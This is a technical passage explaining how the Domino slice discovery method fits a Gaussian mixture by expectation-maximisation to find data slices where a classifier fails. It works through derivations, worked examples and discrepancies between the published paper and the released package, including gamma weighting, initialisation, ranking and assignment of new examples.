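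The cost can be large compared with the gain from sorting errors. Suppose that two coordinates have a correlation of ρ = 0.9 within a slice. Ignoring it costs

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)=-\tfrac12\ln 0.19\approx 0.83$$

nats per example. That is more than the 0.69 nats gained by separating false positives from false negatives. The model can recover part of the loss by placing several small components along the slope. Those components improve the fit by following the shape of the data, and they may all have the same error rate.

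### One component per example

Eyuboglu and colleagues define slices as groups that may overlap, but the mixture model's first draw assigns each example to exactly one component. *GH-ESD* (2025) observes that most slice discovery methods likewise implicitly treat slices as a partition, formed either by dividing the embedding space or by combining attributes. It adds that finding slices for object detection requires reasoning about the individual objects in an image and their relative positions.

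The mixture model assumes that each example comes from exactly one component, even though slices can overlap. Suppose a classifier does badly on X-rays of collapsed lungs without drains and also on X-rays taken at the bedside. A bedside X-ray of a collapsed lung without a drain belongs to both slices. The mixture might give it a 50% probability for each, but those probabilities express uncertainty about which component it came from, not membership in both.

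This matters when a user turns the probabilities into lists. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) extends Domino's mixture to medical images combined with text and scan metadata, and keeps only the examples whose probability for a slice exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 50% or more, no example can appear in two slices, and the bedside X-ray of an undrained lung appears in neither. The function in Domino's code that makes yes-or-no assignments compares only the reported slices and puts every example in the most likely one, even if the example almost certainly came from a component that Domino did not report.

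The model can also give the overlap its own component. This helps if the classifier does especially badly there, but it uses up components quickly. Five yes-or-no attributes can combine in 32 ways, which is more than the default number of components.

### A fixed number of components

The user has to choose the number of components in advance. By default, Domino fits 25 components but reports only 5, because the model must also account for the examples that the classifier gets right, which make up 95% of the invented test set. The log-likelihood sums gains over all examples, so large groups have an advantage. A component that improves the fit of 2,000 correctly classified X-rays by 0.1 nats each adds 200 nats, while one that improves the fit of a 50-image error slice by 3 nats per image adds 150. With too few components, the model merges small slices with neighbouring groups, while with too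 many it splits a slice into pieces and may have to estimate 128 means and 128 variances from a piece with 20 examples.

Domino's default initialization also limits the number of classes. It gives every cell of the confusion matrix at least one component, and the code stops with an error if there are fewer components than cells. With 25 components, this allows at most five classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a million components. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* avoids this limit by treating one class as positive and all others as negative, which discards the information about which wrong class the classifier chose.

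Konforti and colleagues note that the number of slices strongly affects their quality and that researchers often choose it by rule of thumb. A standard way to estimate the number from the data is to use a Bayesian mixture that assigns a probability to each possible number of components. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that this method fails if the true groups differ even slightly from the assumed shape. As the data grow, the model keeps adding components to fit the groups' true shape more closely, so the probability of any particular number falls to zero. If the user sets an upper limit, the estimate typically ends up at the limit.

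Domino fixes the number of components instead of estimating it, so the proof doesn't directly apply. But real slices are unlikely to be exactly Gaussian, so there is no reason to expect 25 fitted components to match 25 real groups. Collecting more X-rays would not reveal the right number either. A user can instead fit the model with several numbers of components and check which slices recur.

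## How is the model fitted by expectation-maximisation?

Fitting the model means finding the weights, means, variances and class probabilities that maximise the log-likelihood. No formula gives them directly, because nobody knows which component each example came from. If we knew, the best parameters would be simple averages, such as the mean embedding of a component's members. Bayes' rule can give each example's probability of belonging to each component, but it needs the parameters to do so. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess about the memberships, then alternates between calculating the parameters and calculating the membership probabilities. Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin named the procedure in 1977, although statisticians had already used special cases of it.

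With its default settings, Domino's released package works through these steps:

1. Reduce each embedding to 128 numbers by principal component analysis.
2. Assign the examples provisionally to 25 components, using the cells of the confusion matrix.
3. Calculate each component's parameters from these assignments.
4. Recalculate the membership probabilities from the parameters (the E-step), then the parameters from the probabilities (the M-step).
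5. Repeat step 4 until the average log-likelihood changes by less than 0.001, or for at most 100 rounds.
6. Rank the components by the gap between their predictions and their labels.
7. Return the top five as slices.

The formulas below keep gamma at 1, which is also the package's default.

### Reducing the embedding

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most and keeps the first 128. Eyuboglu and colleagues use it for long embeddings, such as those with more than 256 numbers, because it makes fitting much faster. With 10,000 X-rays and 25 components, each E-step evaluates 32 million one-dimensional bell curves at 128 dimensions and 128 million at 512. By default, the package reduces every embedding, even those with 256 numbers, such as one of the two kinds that Eyuboglu and colleagues trained for chest X-rays.

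The reduction ignores labels and predictions, so it can discard a direction that separates a slice from the rest of the data. Suppose a slice makes up 4% of the data and lies two units away from everything else along one direction. The slice adds only 0.04 × 0.96 × 2² ≈ 0.15 to the variance in that direction. If the data vary more along 128 other directions, for reasons unrelated to the errors, the reduction drops this one and the mixture model cannot use it to find the slice.

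### The E-step

Write *fᵢⱼ* for the term that component *j* contributes to the likelihood of example *i*:

$$f_{ij}=w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability that component *j* produced the example is its term divided by the sum over all components:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{f_{ij}}{\sum_{k} f_{ik}}$$

This probability is the *responsibility* of component *j* for example *i*. The responsibilities for one example add up to 1.

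A small case with one-dimensional embeddings shows how the factors combine. Components A and B have equal weights, a variance of 1, and means of 0 and 1 respectively. A gives label 0 a probability of 0.9, and B gives it 0.1. Both give prediction 1 a probability of 0.9. The example is a false positive with label 0, prediction 1 and an embedding of 0.8.

The embedding is closer to B. The ratio of the two bell curves is exp(−0.8²/2) / exp(−0.2²/2) = 0.74, so on the embedding alone A's responsibility would be 0.74/1.74 = 0.43. The label favours A by 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. The weights and the prediction factors are the same for both components and cancel. The combined ratio is 0.74 × 9 = 6.67, which gives

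$$r_A=\frac{6.67}{6.67+1}=0.87$$

The label moved the example into the farther component. The prediction had no influence, although it is wrong, because the two components do not differ in their predictions. The model uses only how typical the label and the prediction are of each component, and does not directly use whether the prediction is wrong.

With 128 dimensions, the product of the densities can be tiny. For a typical member of a component with unit variances, it is about 10⁻⁷⁹. Domino's code therefore adds the logarithms of the densities instead of multiplying them. It also adds about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to each class probability so that it never takes the logarithm of zero. If a component has never held a given label, an example with that label therefore has its log-likelihood under that component reduced by 36 nats instead of being ruled out, and a much better fit to the embedding can outweigh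 that penalty.

### The M-step

The M-step treats the responsibilities as fixed and chooses the parameters that maximise the expected log-likelihood of examples and memberships together:

$$Q=\sum_i\sum_j r_{ij}\Big[\ln w_j+\ln\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)+\ln p_j(y_i)+\ln \hat p_j(\hat y_i)\Big]$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each kind of parameter has its own term and can be solved for separately. Let *Nⱼ* be the sum of component *j*'s responsibilities, which is its effective number of members.

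The weights must add up to 1, so their solution needs a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative to zero gives *Nⱼ*/*wⱼ* = λ for every component. Since the *Nⱼ* add up to *n*, λ must be *n*, and

$$w_j=\frac{N_j}{n}$$

For coordinate *d* of the mean, the condition is that Σᵢ *rᵢⱼ*(*z*ᵢ*d* − μⱼ*d*)/σ²ⱼ*d* equals zero. The variance cancels, which leaves a weighted average:

$$\mu_{jd}=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}\,z_{id}$$

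The derivative with respect to the variance is −*Nⱼ*/(2σ²) + Σᵢ *rᵢⱼ*(*z* − μ)²/(2σ⁴), and setting this to zero gives a weighted variance:

$$\sigma_{jd}^2=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}\,(z_{id}-\mu_{jd})^2$$

The class probabilities must add up to 1 within each component, so the argument is the same as for the weights. The solutions are weighted shares:

$$p_j(c)=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} r_{ij},\qquad \hat p_j(c)=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{i:\,\hat y_i=c} r_{ij}$$

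To continue the small case, add two more examples and apply the same E-step to them:

| Example | Embedding | Label | Prediction | Responsibility of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.87 |
| True negative | 2.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| True positive | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

A's effective size is 0.87 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.57. The examples with label 0 supply 1.47 of this, so A's new probability for label 0 is 1.47/1.57 = 0.94. The other updates work the same way:

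| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mean | 0 | 1.35 | 1 | 1.03 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Probability of label 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Probability of prediction 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The true negative at 2.3 has pulled A's mean past B's. Although B was nearer, 60% of that example went to A because of its label. The two components now also differ in their predictions, so the prediction factor will no longer cancel in the next E-step.

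Konforti and colleagues fit a related mixture by stochastic gradient descent instead of EM. Stochastic gradient descent takes many small steps and needs no closed-form updates.

### Why the likelihood cannot fall

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models*, describe EM as repeatedly maximising a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. For any responsibilities that add up to 1,

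$$\ln\sum_j f_{ij}=\ln\sum_j r_{ij}\,\frac{f_{ij}}{r_{ij}}\;\ge\;\sum_j r_{ij}\ln\frac{f_{ij}}{r_{ij}}$$

Call the right-hand side, summed over all examples, *F*(*r*, φ). The E-step sets each *rᵢⱼ* to *fᵢⱼ* divided by the sum of the terms. The ratio *fᵢⱼ*/*rᵢⱼ* is then the same for every component, and the average of identical numbers loses nothing, so the two sides are equal. The M-step maximises *F* over the parameters, because *F* differs from *Q* only by an amount that does not depend on them. Together the two steps give

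$$\ell(\phi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;F(r,\phi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;F(r,\phi_{\text{old}})\;=\;\ell(\phi_{\text{old}})$$

In the small case, one round raises the log-likelihood of the three examples from −10.00 to −7.04. The true positive's contribution drops from −1.84 to −2.38, which is possible because expectation-maximisation guarantees only that the total won't decrease. Likewise, a round on real data can fit a small slice worse if it fits the rest of the data better.

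### Local maxima

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it guarantees only a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer help. Jin and colleagues showed that such a point can be much worse than the best fit, even with unlimited data and groups that are equally large, perfectly spherical and far apart. In their example, two of the three true groups are much closer to each other than to the third. One fitted component covers both of the close groups, and the other two share the distant one. Moving one of those two components to the close groups would improve the fit, but every small step in that direction makes it worse. The log-likelihood can fall short of the best value by any amount, depending on how far away the third group is.

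The same arrangement would hide a slice. Two components might split a large group of correctly classified healthy lungs, while a single component covers both the undrained lungs and a neighbouring group that the classifier classifies well, which would dilute the slice's errors.

Jin and colleagues also proved that EM with randomly chosen starting centres converges to a bad solution with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᶜᴹ, where *M* is the number of components and *c* is a positive constant. The number of random restarts needed for a good fit therefore grows exponentially with *M*. Their proof covers mixtures with known weights and variances and no labels, so it does not show how often Domino fails, but it is a reason to choose the starting point carefully.

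Fitting more components than there are groups can help. In *Global Convergence of Gradient EM for Over-Parameterized Gaussian Mixtures*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved this for a variant of EM that moves the means by one gradient step per round. From a random start, it finds the true mixture if the number of components exceeds the true number *m* by a factor of order log *m*. Previously, EM had such a guarantee only for two components.

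The proof requires spherical groups whose centres are at least a large constant times √(*dn*) standard deviations apart, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of fitted components. With Domino's 128 dimensions and 25 components, the required distance is about 57 standard deviations times that constant, whereas two random members of the same group are typically only 16 standard deviations apart. Lungs with and without a drain are very unlikely to meet that requirement, so the theorem supports using spare components but does not guarantee that any particular fit is good.

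Another difficulty is that the model also estimates variances, so a component can shrink onto a single example, and the likelihood grows without limit as the component's variances approach zero. scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture*, the general-purpose program that Domino's code extends, prevents this unlimited growth by adding 0.000001 to every variance. A component centred on one example with its variances at that floor still has a log density 884 nats higher at its centre than one with unit variances, so a tiny component with a very high likelihood may be an artefact. The added constant also moves the M-step slightly off the exact maximum, which hardly matters unless the variances are close to the floor.

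### Starting from the confusion matrix

Gaussian mixtures are usually initialised with k-means, which groups points around centres by distance alone. When Eyuboglu and colleagues did this, they got components that mixed false positives with true positives, as one would expect from the E-step formula. Suppose two neighbouring clusters contain only X-rays with the prediction "collapsed", and 90% of the X-rays in each are truly collapsed. The label factor is then the same for both clusters and cancels, like the prediction factor in the small case. EM therefore does little to separate the false positives from the true positives, and it tends to stay near its starting point.

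Domino instead assigns each component to one cell of the confusion matrix, going round the cells in turn. With two classes and 25 components, Domino's code gives seven components to the true negatives and six to each of the other cells. In the invented test set of 10,000 X-rays, the starting sizes would be roughly as follows:

| Cell | X-rays | Components | X-rays per component |
|---|---|---|---|
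| True negatives | 7,800 | 7 | 1,114 |
| True positives | 1,700 | 6 | 283 |
| False negatives | 300 | 6 | 50 |
| False positives | 200 | 6 | 33 |

The errors are 5% of the data but get 12 of the 25 components. This initially offsets the advantage that large groups have in the log-likelihood.

Without random noise, components with the same cell would start out identical, and EM could never separate them because they would always get the same responsibilities and therefore the same updates. In the formula that Eyuboglu and colleagues give, an example's entry is 1 plus noise for each component with the example's own cell, and noise alone for every other component. The noise lies between 0 and 0.001, and each example's entries are then scaled to add up to 1.

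The code adds the noise after scaling the entries, when an entry of 1 has already shrunk to a sixth or a seventh, so the noise has a larger effect. In the invented test set, about 1.4% of a false-negative component's initial content would come from other cells under the published formula, and about 9% under the code. The paper's description of initial clusters in which "almost all" examples share a cell fits the formula better than the code.

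After initialisation, a component need not keep to the cell it started from. For a false negative in the invented test set, the weights and class probabilities initially favour a false-negative component over a true-positive one by a factor of about 13, or 2.5 nats, but the 128-dimensional embedding can easily outweigh that. A component that began with missed undrained lungs can therefore pick up the undrained lungs that the classifier got right.

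The default 25 components allow at most five classes. With five, each cell gets only one component, so two different causes of the same confusion start in the same one. A cell with no examples still gets a component, which starts from noise as a low-weight copy of the whole dataset. The package also offers k-means and random starts, which do not limit the number of classes. However, the k-means option clusters only the embeddings, so it again mixes error types.

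### Stopping

The package stops fitting when the average log-likelihood changes by less than 0.001 nats per example, a threshold it inherits from scikit-learn. For 10,000 X-rays, that is a total of 10 nats. If only a slice of 50 X-rays is still improving, fitting stops once a round gains an average of less than 0.2 nats per X-ray in the slice, although further rounds might still change the slice substantially.

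The copies that share a cell make this more serious because they separate slowly at first. In the invented test set, the means of two false-negative components start less than a thousandth of a standard deviation apart in each coordinate. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 within the cell, a small gap in the direction in which they rise together grows by a factor of about 1.9 per round and takes about eleven rounds to reach one standard deviation. The early rounds of this separation add almost nothing to the likelihood. Fitting normally continues because other parts of the model are still improving, but if those parts settle early, it can stop with several near-copies of the same component.

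scikit-learn can run the fitting from several starts and keep the one with the highest likelihood, but the default is a single start, and Domino's main interface has no setting to change it. A user can fit the model several times with different random seeds and compare the slices. If a slice appears in only one run, it may depend on the starting noise. The run with the highest likelihood is not necessarily the most useful one, because nearly all the parameters describe the embeddings, and a better description of the healthy lungs can outweigh a worse one of the errors.

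### Soft predictions

So far each prediction has been a single class, but the usage example in Domino's documentation passes the classifier's probabilities instead. These soft predictions affect every stage of the fitting. At the start, if the classifier gives a collapsed lung a 70% probability of being collapsed, the lung is assigned 70% to the true-positive components and 30% to the false-negative ones, even though the prediction is correct.

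Write *qᵢ*(*c*) for the probability that the classifier gives to class *c*. The E-step uses the weighted average described earlier, and the M-step uses a similar one:

$$\text{E-step factor: }\sum_c q_i(c)\,\hat p_j(c),\qquad\text{M-step update: }\hat p_j(c)=\frac{1}{N_j}\sum_i r_{ij}\,q_i(c)$$

The two formulas come from different objectives. Given the E-step factor, the M-step should maximise the sum of *rᵢⱼ* ln Σ*c* *qᵢ*(*c*) *p̂ⱼ*(*c*). The average in the second formula instead maximises the sum of *rᵢⱼ* Σ*c* *qᵢ*(*c*) ln *p̂ⱼ*(*c*), where the logarithm is inside the sum over classes.

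Suppose the classifier gives every member of a component a 70% probability of a collapsed lung, and the component's own probability for that prediction is currently 0.9. As before, the E-step factor is 0.66, and its logarithm is −0.42. The package's M-step changes the component's probability to the average, 0.7. This makes the fit worse, because the factor falls to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and its logarithm to −0.54. Exact maximisation would set the probability to 1, giving a factor of 0.70 and a logarithm of −0.36.

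With soft predictions, the proof that the likelihood cannot fall no longer applies, and the package does not check for a fall. Its stopping rule uses the absolute size of the change, so it continues after a large drop and returns the parameters from the last round. The slices can still be good, since an average probability of 0.7 describes the members better than the "optimal" value of 1 would. A user can restore the guarantee by passing each prediction as a single class, because the two formulas then reduce to the exact ones. Another solution is to replace the E-step factor with the product of the terms *p̂ⱼ*(*c*) raised to the power *qᵢ*(*c*), for which the package's update is the correct maximum.

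### Ranking the components

To choose which components to report, Eyuboglu and colleagues add up the absolute differences between prediction and label probabilities over all classes. Domino's code takes only the largest signed difference, the one for the class that the classifier over-predicts most:

$$\text{Paper: }\sum_c\big|\hat p_j(c)-p_j(c)\big|\qquad\qquad\text{Package: }\max_c\big(\hat p_j(c)-p_j(c)\big)$$

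With two classes, the differences are equal and opposite, so the paper's score is always twice the package's and the order is the same. With more classes, the order can change. Take two components in which every true label is class 1:

| Predictions in the component | Error rate | Paper's score | Package's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% class 1, 30% class 2, 30% class 3 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 60% class 1, 40% class 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 0.4 |

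The first component ranks highest under the paper's rule, while the second component ranks highest under the package's rule, which favours errors that all go to the same wrong class. Such errors may be easier to explain, but they are not always more frequent.

Neither score is an error rate, although Domino's documentation uses that term. For two classes and single-class predictions, the package's score after an M-step is

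$$\frac{|\text{false positives}-\text{false negatives}|}{N_j}$$

where each example counts in proportion to its responsibility. If all the errors are of one type, this is the error rate, as with the undrained lungs (240/400 = 0.6). Otherwise the two types cancel. A component of 100 X-rays with 30 false negatives and 20 false positives scores 0.10, below one with 12 false negatives and no other errors. The 60 bedside errors, half of each type, score zero under both rules.

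Soft predictions can also distort the ranking. Suppose one component contains 100 collapsed lungs, and the classifier gives each a 55% probability of being collapsed. It classifies all of them correctly, but the average prediction is 0.45 below the label, so the component's score is 0.45. A second component also contains 100 collapsed lungs, but the classifier gives 60 of them a probability of 99% and the other 40 a probability of 1%. It misses those 40, yet the component's score is only 0.40. The component without errors ranks higher because the classifier is unsure about all its members.

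The score also doesn't account for a component's size. A component of three missed collapsed lungs scores 1 and outranks the component of 400 undrained ones. As *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) explains, PlaneSpot instead multiplies the error rate by the number of errors. That gives 1 × 3 = 3 for the component of three and 0.6 × 240 = 144 for the undrained lungs.

Domino reports its top five components even if the classifier does well on all of them, because the ranking has no minimum score. Edisa, a mixture-model method for text classifiers from *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022), instead counts a component as an error slice only if the classifier's accuracy on its members is below a chosen threshold. Domino's users can apply a similar threshold, because all 25 components remain available after fitting. A component's actual error rate is the sum of the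 responsibilities of the misclassified examples, divided by *Nⱼ*. Ranking by this rate also finds components with equal numbers of false positives and false negatives.

### Assigning new examples

A user normally fits the mixture on one set of data and then looks for the slices in another. Domino's code projects the new embeddings onto the same 128 directions and runs a single E-step with the fitted parameters. It computes the responsibilities of all 25 components, then returns only the columns for the five reported slices, without rescaling them. According to the documentation, each example's five probabilities add up to 1, but for a correctly classified healthy lung they may add up to almost 0. The unscaled values are more useful here because a low total shows that the example belongs to none of the reported slices.

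The function for yes-or-no assignments discards this information because it assigns every example to one of the reported slices. A healthy lung with probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0, 0 and 0 goes into the second slice, although the model gives a 99.96% probability that it belongs to none of the five. If all five probabilities are too small for the computer to represent, they round to zero and the example goes into the first slice, because the maximum function returns the first of several equal values.

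The effect on a measured slice can be large. Suppose a reported slice contains the 400 undrained lungs, of which the classifier gets 160 right, but 2,000 other X-rays also end up in it, of which the classifier gets 1,950 right. The accuracy on the slice is then (160 + 1,950)/2,400 = 88%, instead of the 40% for the undrained lungs alone. A developer who used these assignments to check the slice on new data might conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

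It is safer to accept only examples whose probability is above a threshold, such as 0.5. Edisa also avoids forced assignments. Hua and colleagues describe how it compares all the components, including those that are not error slices, and puts each new example in the most likely one.

Users who look at only the top few examples of a slice also need a way to order them. Responsibilities do this poorly because many are practically tied. In 128 dimensions, one component often fits far better than all the others, and a lead of 10 nats already gives a responsibility of 0.99995. An unusual X-ray far from every centre can also have a responsibility this high, because the other components only need to fit much worse. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* instead orders the members of each slice by their likelihood under its component, which favours examples close to the component's centre.

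New patients do not come with a true label. Each component's label probabilities add up to 1, so summing over the possible labels removes the label factor, and the mixture class in Domino's code omits this factor when it receives no labels. The model then assigns the example using only its embedding and prediction. In the small case, A's responsibility for the false positive at 0.8 falls from 0.87 with the label to 0.43 without it, so the example would go to B.

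## How is coherence traded against underperformance?

The model fitted so far counts the embedding, the label and the prediction once each. Domino has a setting that changes this balance, the label-and-prediction weight *gamma* (γ), which is an exponent on the two class probabilities:

$$\ell_\gamma(\phi)=\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} w_j\;\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\;p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\;\hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}$$

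When gamma is 0, both factors equal 1 and have no effect. When gamma is 1, the formula is the ordinary likelihood. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, values above 1 make the slices more likely to underperform but possibly less coherent, and values below 1 do the reverse.

### Gamma acts only through the responsibilities

Taking logarithms turns the exponent into a multiplier, so the M-step's objective contains γ ln *pⱼ*(*yᵢ*). Gamma then cancels. Write *N*ⱼ꜀ for the sum of component *j*'s responsibilities over the examples with label *c*. The label probabilities have to maximise γ Σ꜀ *N*ⱼ꜀ ln *pⱼ*(*c*) while adding up to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the condition for a maximum is γ*N*ⱼ꜀/*pⱼ*(*c*) = λ. Summing over the classes gives λ = γ*Nⱼ*, and therefore

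$$p_j(c)=\frac{\gamma N_{jc}}{\gamma N_j}=\frac{N_{jc}}{N_j}$$

This is the same weighted share as before. The prediction probabilities work the same way, and the updates for the weights, means and variances do not contain gamma. Domino's code therefore applies the exponent only in the E-step.

The false positive from the earlier small case shows the effect. Its embedding is 0.8, component A has mean 0 and gives its label a probability of 0.9, and component B has mean 1 and gives it 0.1. The embedding favours B slightly (a ratio of 0.74), and the label favours A by 9 to the power gamma:

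| Gamma | Responsibility of A | Embedding at which A and B tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 4.9 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 22.5 |

At gamma 10, an example with this label would have to lie more than 21 standard deviations beyond B's mean before B became the more likely component.

### A weighted score instead of a likelihood

In a true likelihood, the probabilities of all possible labels add up to 1. With gamma 10, the factors for a component that gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 add up to only 0.35, and for a component with 0.5 and 0.5 they add up to 0.002. The objective is therefore a weighted score rather than a true likelihood. When gamma is a whole number such as 10, the objective is the likelihood of a dataset in which every label and prediction appears ten times and the model treats the copies as independent evidence.

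Dividing each factor by its sum would restore a true likelihood, but gamma would then have no effect. The fitted probabilities would shift until the rescaled factors matched the ordinary shares, so the responsibilities would be the same as with gamma set to 1.

EM still works on the weighted score. The proof that a round of EM cannot lower the objective requires only that the terms be positive, so it holds for any gamma as long as each prediction is a single class. But scores at different gammas are not comparable, because probabilities are at most 1 and raising them to a higher power can only shrink them. A user who picked the gamma with the best fitted score would always choose gamma = 0.

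The score also shows which groups a given gamma tends to break up. Take a component whose members' embeddings do not differ by label or prediction, and split it into the cells of its confusion matrix. The gain per example is

$$\gamma\,\big[H(Y)+H(\hat Y)\big]-H(Y,\hat Y)$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels or predictions are, which is zero when all members agree. At gamma 1 this is the mutual information from before. For the 400 undrained lungs in the invented test set, all the labels agree and the predictions split 160 to 240, so the gain is (γ − 1) × 0.67 nats. It is exactly zero at gamma 1. At gamma 10 it is 6.1 nats per X-ray, so the score strongly favours separating the 240 missed lungs from the 160 that the classifier got right. A user would then see a slice with an error rate of 100%, when the rate for undrained patients is 60%.

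The package can avoid this because it weights labels and predictions separately, as its documentation page, Domino's *Slice*, explains. With a label weight of 10 and a prediction weight of 1, the score still favours components with a single true class, but separating hits from misses among similar X-rays does not raise it. Setting the undrained lungs apart from the drained ones then depends more on the embedding.

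### Why the number of dimensions matters

In one dimension, a label at gamma 1 was enough to move an example. In 128 dimensions it usually isn't. Suppose two components have unit variances and means that are 0.5 apart in every coordinate. For a typical member of B, the embedding favours B by

$$\tfrac12\times128\times0.5^2=16\ \text{nats}$$

with a standard deviation of 5.7. A label probability of 0.9 against 0.1 is worth 2.2 nats at gamma 1 and 22 at gamma 10. If some of B's members have the label that is typical of A, fewer than 1% of them would move to A at gamma 1, but about 85% would at gamma 10. The two kinds of evidence balance at a gamma of about 7.3. With 512 such coordinates they would balance at about 29.

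Embedding coordinates that carry no information also add to the embedding's influence on which component an example is assigned to. If two components each hold 50 random X-rays from the same population, their estimated means differ by chance. This difference favours a member's own component by an average of 128/50 ≈ 2.6 nats, more than the 2.2 nats from the label. Rescaling the embedding has no effect, however, because the fitted variances rescale with it. This is an advantage over k-means with the loss added as an extra coordinate, where the result depends on the units.

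Hua and colleagues tested the link between weight and dimension in Edisa, their mixture model for text. Edisa applies its exponent to the embedding, so a small weight there acts like a large gamma. They used the fitted model to flag likely errors in new data, and measured the share of flagged examples that the classifier got wrong. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, Edisa flagged only four sentences with 256 dimensions and an embedding weight of 0.15, one of them correctly. With the weight lowered to 0.05, it flagged 39, of which 56% were errors. With all 1,024 original dimensions, it flagged at most four sentences at any of the three weights they tried. Hua and colleagues recommend a smaller embedding weight when more dimensions are kept.

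Plumb and colleagues saw a similar decline in PlaneSpot, which found 85% of planted failures with two-dimensional embeddings and 53% with sixteen-dimensional ones, likely because its single confidence coordinate has less weight alongside sixteen embedding coordinates than alongside two.

### The two extremes

At gamma 0, Domino is an ordinary Gaussian mixture followed by a check for errors. The labels and predictions still determine where the fitting starts and which components rank highest, but they do not affect the responsibilities. The components follow whatever varies most in the images, such as the patient's position or the type of scanner, and a group with many errors appears only if it is one of these clusters.

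At a very large gamma, an example can join only the components that give its label and prediction the highest probability. By default, components are initialised from the confusion matrix, so these are the ones that started from the example's own cell. For a missed collapsed lung in the invented test set, the starting weights and class probabilities favour a false-negative component over a true-positive one by 2.5 nats at gamma 1 and by about 40 at gamma 10. The penalty for a label that a component has never held also grows, from 36 nats to 360, so components seldom leave their cells.

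Within a cell of the confusion matrix, the label and prediction factors are the same for every component and cancel, so the examples in each cell are clustered by their embeddings alone. If the embeddings do not clearly divide the 300 missed lungs, each of the six components that share them is nearly the same as the whole cell.

The ranking then stops being useful. With single-class predictions, a component that contains only false negatives or only false positives has a gap of 1 between its prediction and label probabilities. Twelve of the 25 components would tie for first place, and Domino would report five of them, chosen more or less arbitrarily.

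### When the two aims conflict

If the 200 false alarms in the invented test set were scattered at random among the 8,000 healthy lungs, any coherent group of healthy lungs would have an error rate of about 2.5%, half the overall rate. A high gamma would still produce a component made up of false alarms, with an error rate of 100% and no common theme. No value of gamma would find a group that is both coherent and error-prone, because the data would contain none. The component's high error rate is not evidence of a systematic problem, since a high gamma produces such components from any scattered errors.

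The classifier misses undrained lungs 16 times as often as drained ones, so a miss is evidence, worth ln 16 ≈ 2.8 nats, that the patient has no drain. Where the embedding is ambiguous, this evidence raises both the slice's coherence and its error rate. If the undrained lungs form a compact cluster of their own, the mixture can find them at almost any gamma, and gamma mainly affects how many correct predictions stay in the slice.

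Too much weight on the same evidence makes a group less coherent. If the embeddings separate drained from undrained lungs by 16 nats, a drained lung that the classifier missed stays with the other drained lungs at gamma 1. At gamma 10 the miss counts for 28 nats, which outweighs the 16 nats from the embeddings. Most of the 60 missed lungs with drains then move into the undrained group, which becomes a mix of lungs with and without drains.

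In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, Konforti and colleagues found that error information can improve coherence. Their method fits a mixture with extra terms that favor groups whose members share true and predicted attributes, such as "the left digit is a 2". Adding these terms improved both the match with the planted slices and a score that partly measures how tightly each group clusters. The digits are simple and the attributes describe them completely, so the benefit on photographs or X-rays could well be smaller.

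Yu and colleagues approached the trade-off from the other side, by adding coherence to a search for errors. Their method picks a fixed share of the images so as to maximise the total loss plus a coherence weight times the number of near-neighbour links among the chosen images. They varied the weight on photographs of blond celebrities, for whom the classifier's overall accuracy was 76.4%. Compactness is the average number of links per image:

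| Coherence weight | Accuracy on the slice | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 18.1% | 3.71 |
| 1.5 | 30.1% | 7.14 |
| 2.0 | 33.8% | 8.09 |
| 3.0 | 45.1% | 7.99 |

Up to 0.8, both aims improved. Between 0.8 and 2.0 they conflicted, and at 3.0 both were worse than at 2.0. A search for errors alone didn't find the slice with the most errors, probably because Yu and colleagues chose the images in one dataset and measured the accuracy on similar images in another. The images with the highest losses include one-off mistakes and wrong labels, and new images that resemble them are often easy to classify, so a slice needs some coherence for its errors to recur.

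### Choosing a value

Eyuboglu and colleagues set gamma to 10 in their experiments, but the released package sets both weights to 1, so its defaults don't match the published method. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* kept the published value of 10. Hua and colleagues tuned Domino by hand for text and chose weights of 10 for labels and 40 for predictions.

Plumb and colleagues published a direct test of gamma. They generated simple images of shapes, trained networks to say whether an image contained a square, and planted failures by mislabelling certain kinds of image in the training data. Over 20 such set-ups, Domino's results were:

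| Gamma | Share of planted failures found | Share of reported groups that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 6% |
| 10 | 72% | 3% |
| 15 | 70% | 6% |
| 20 | 60% | 9% |

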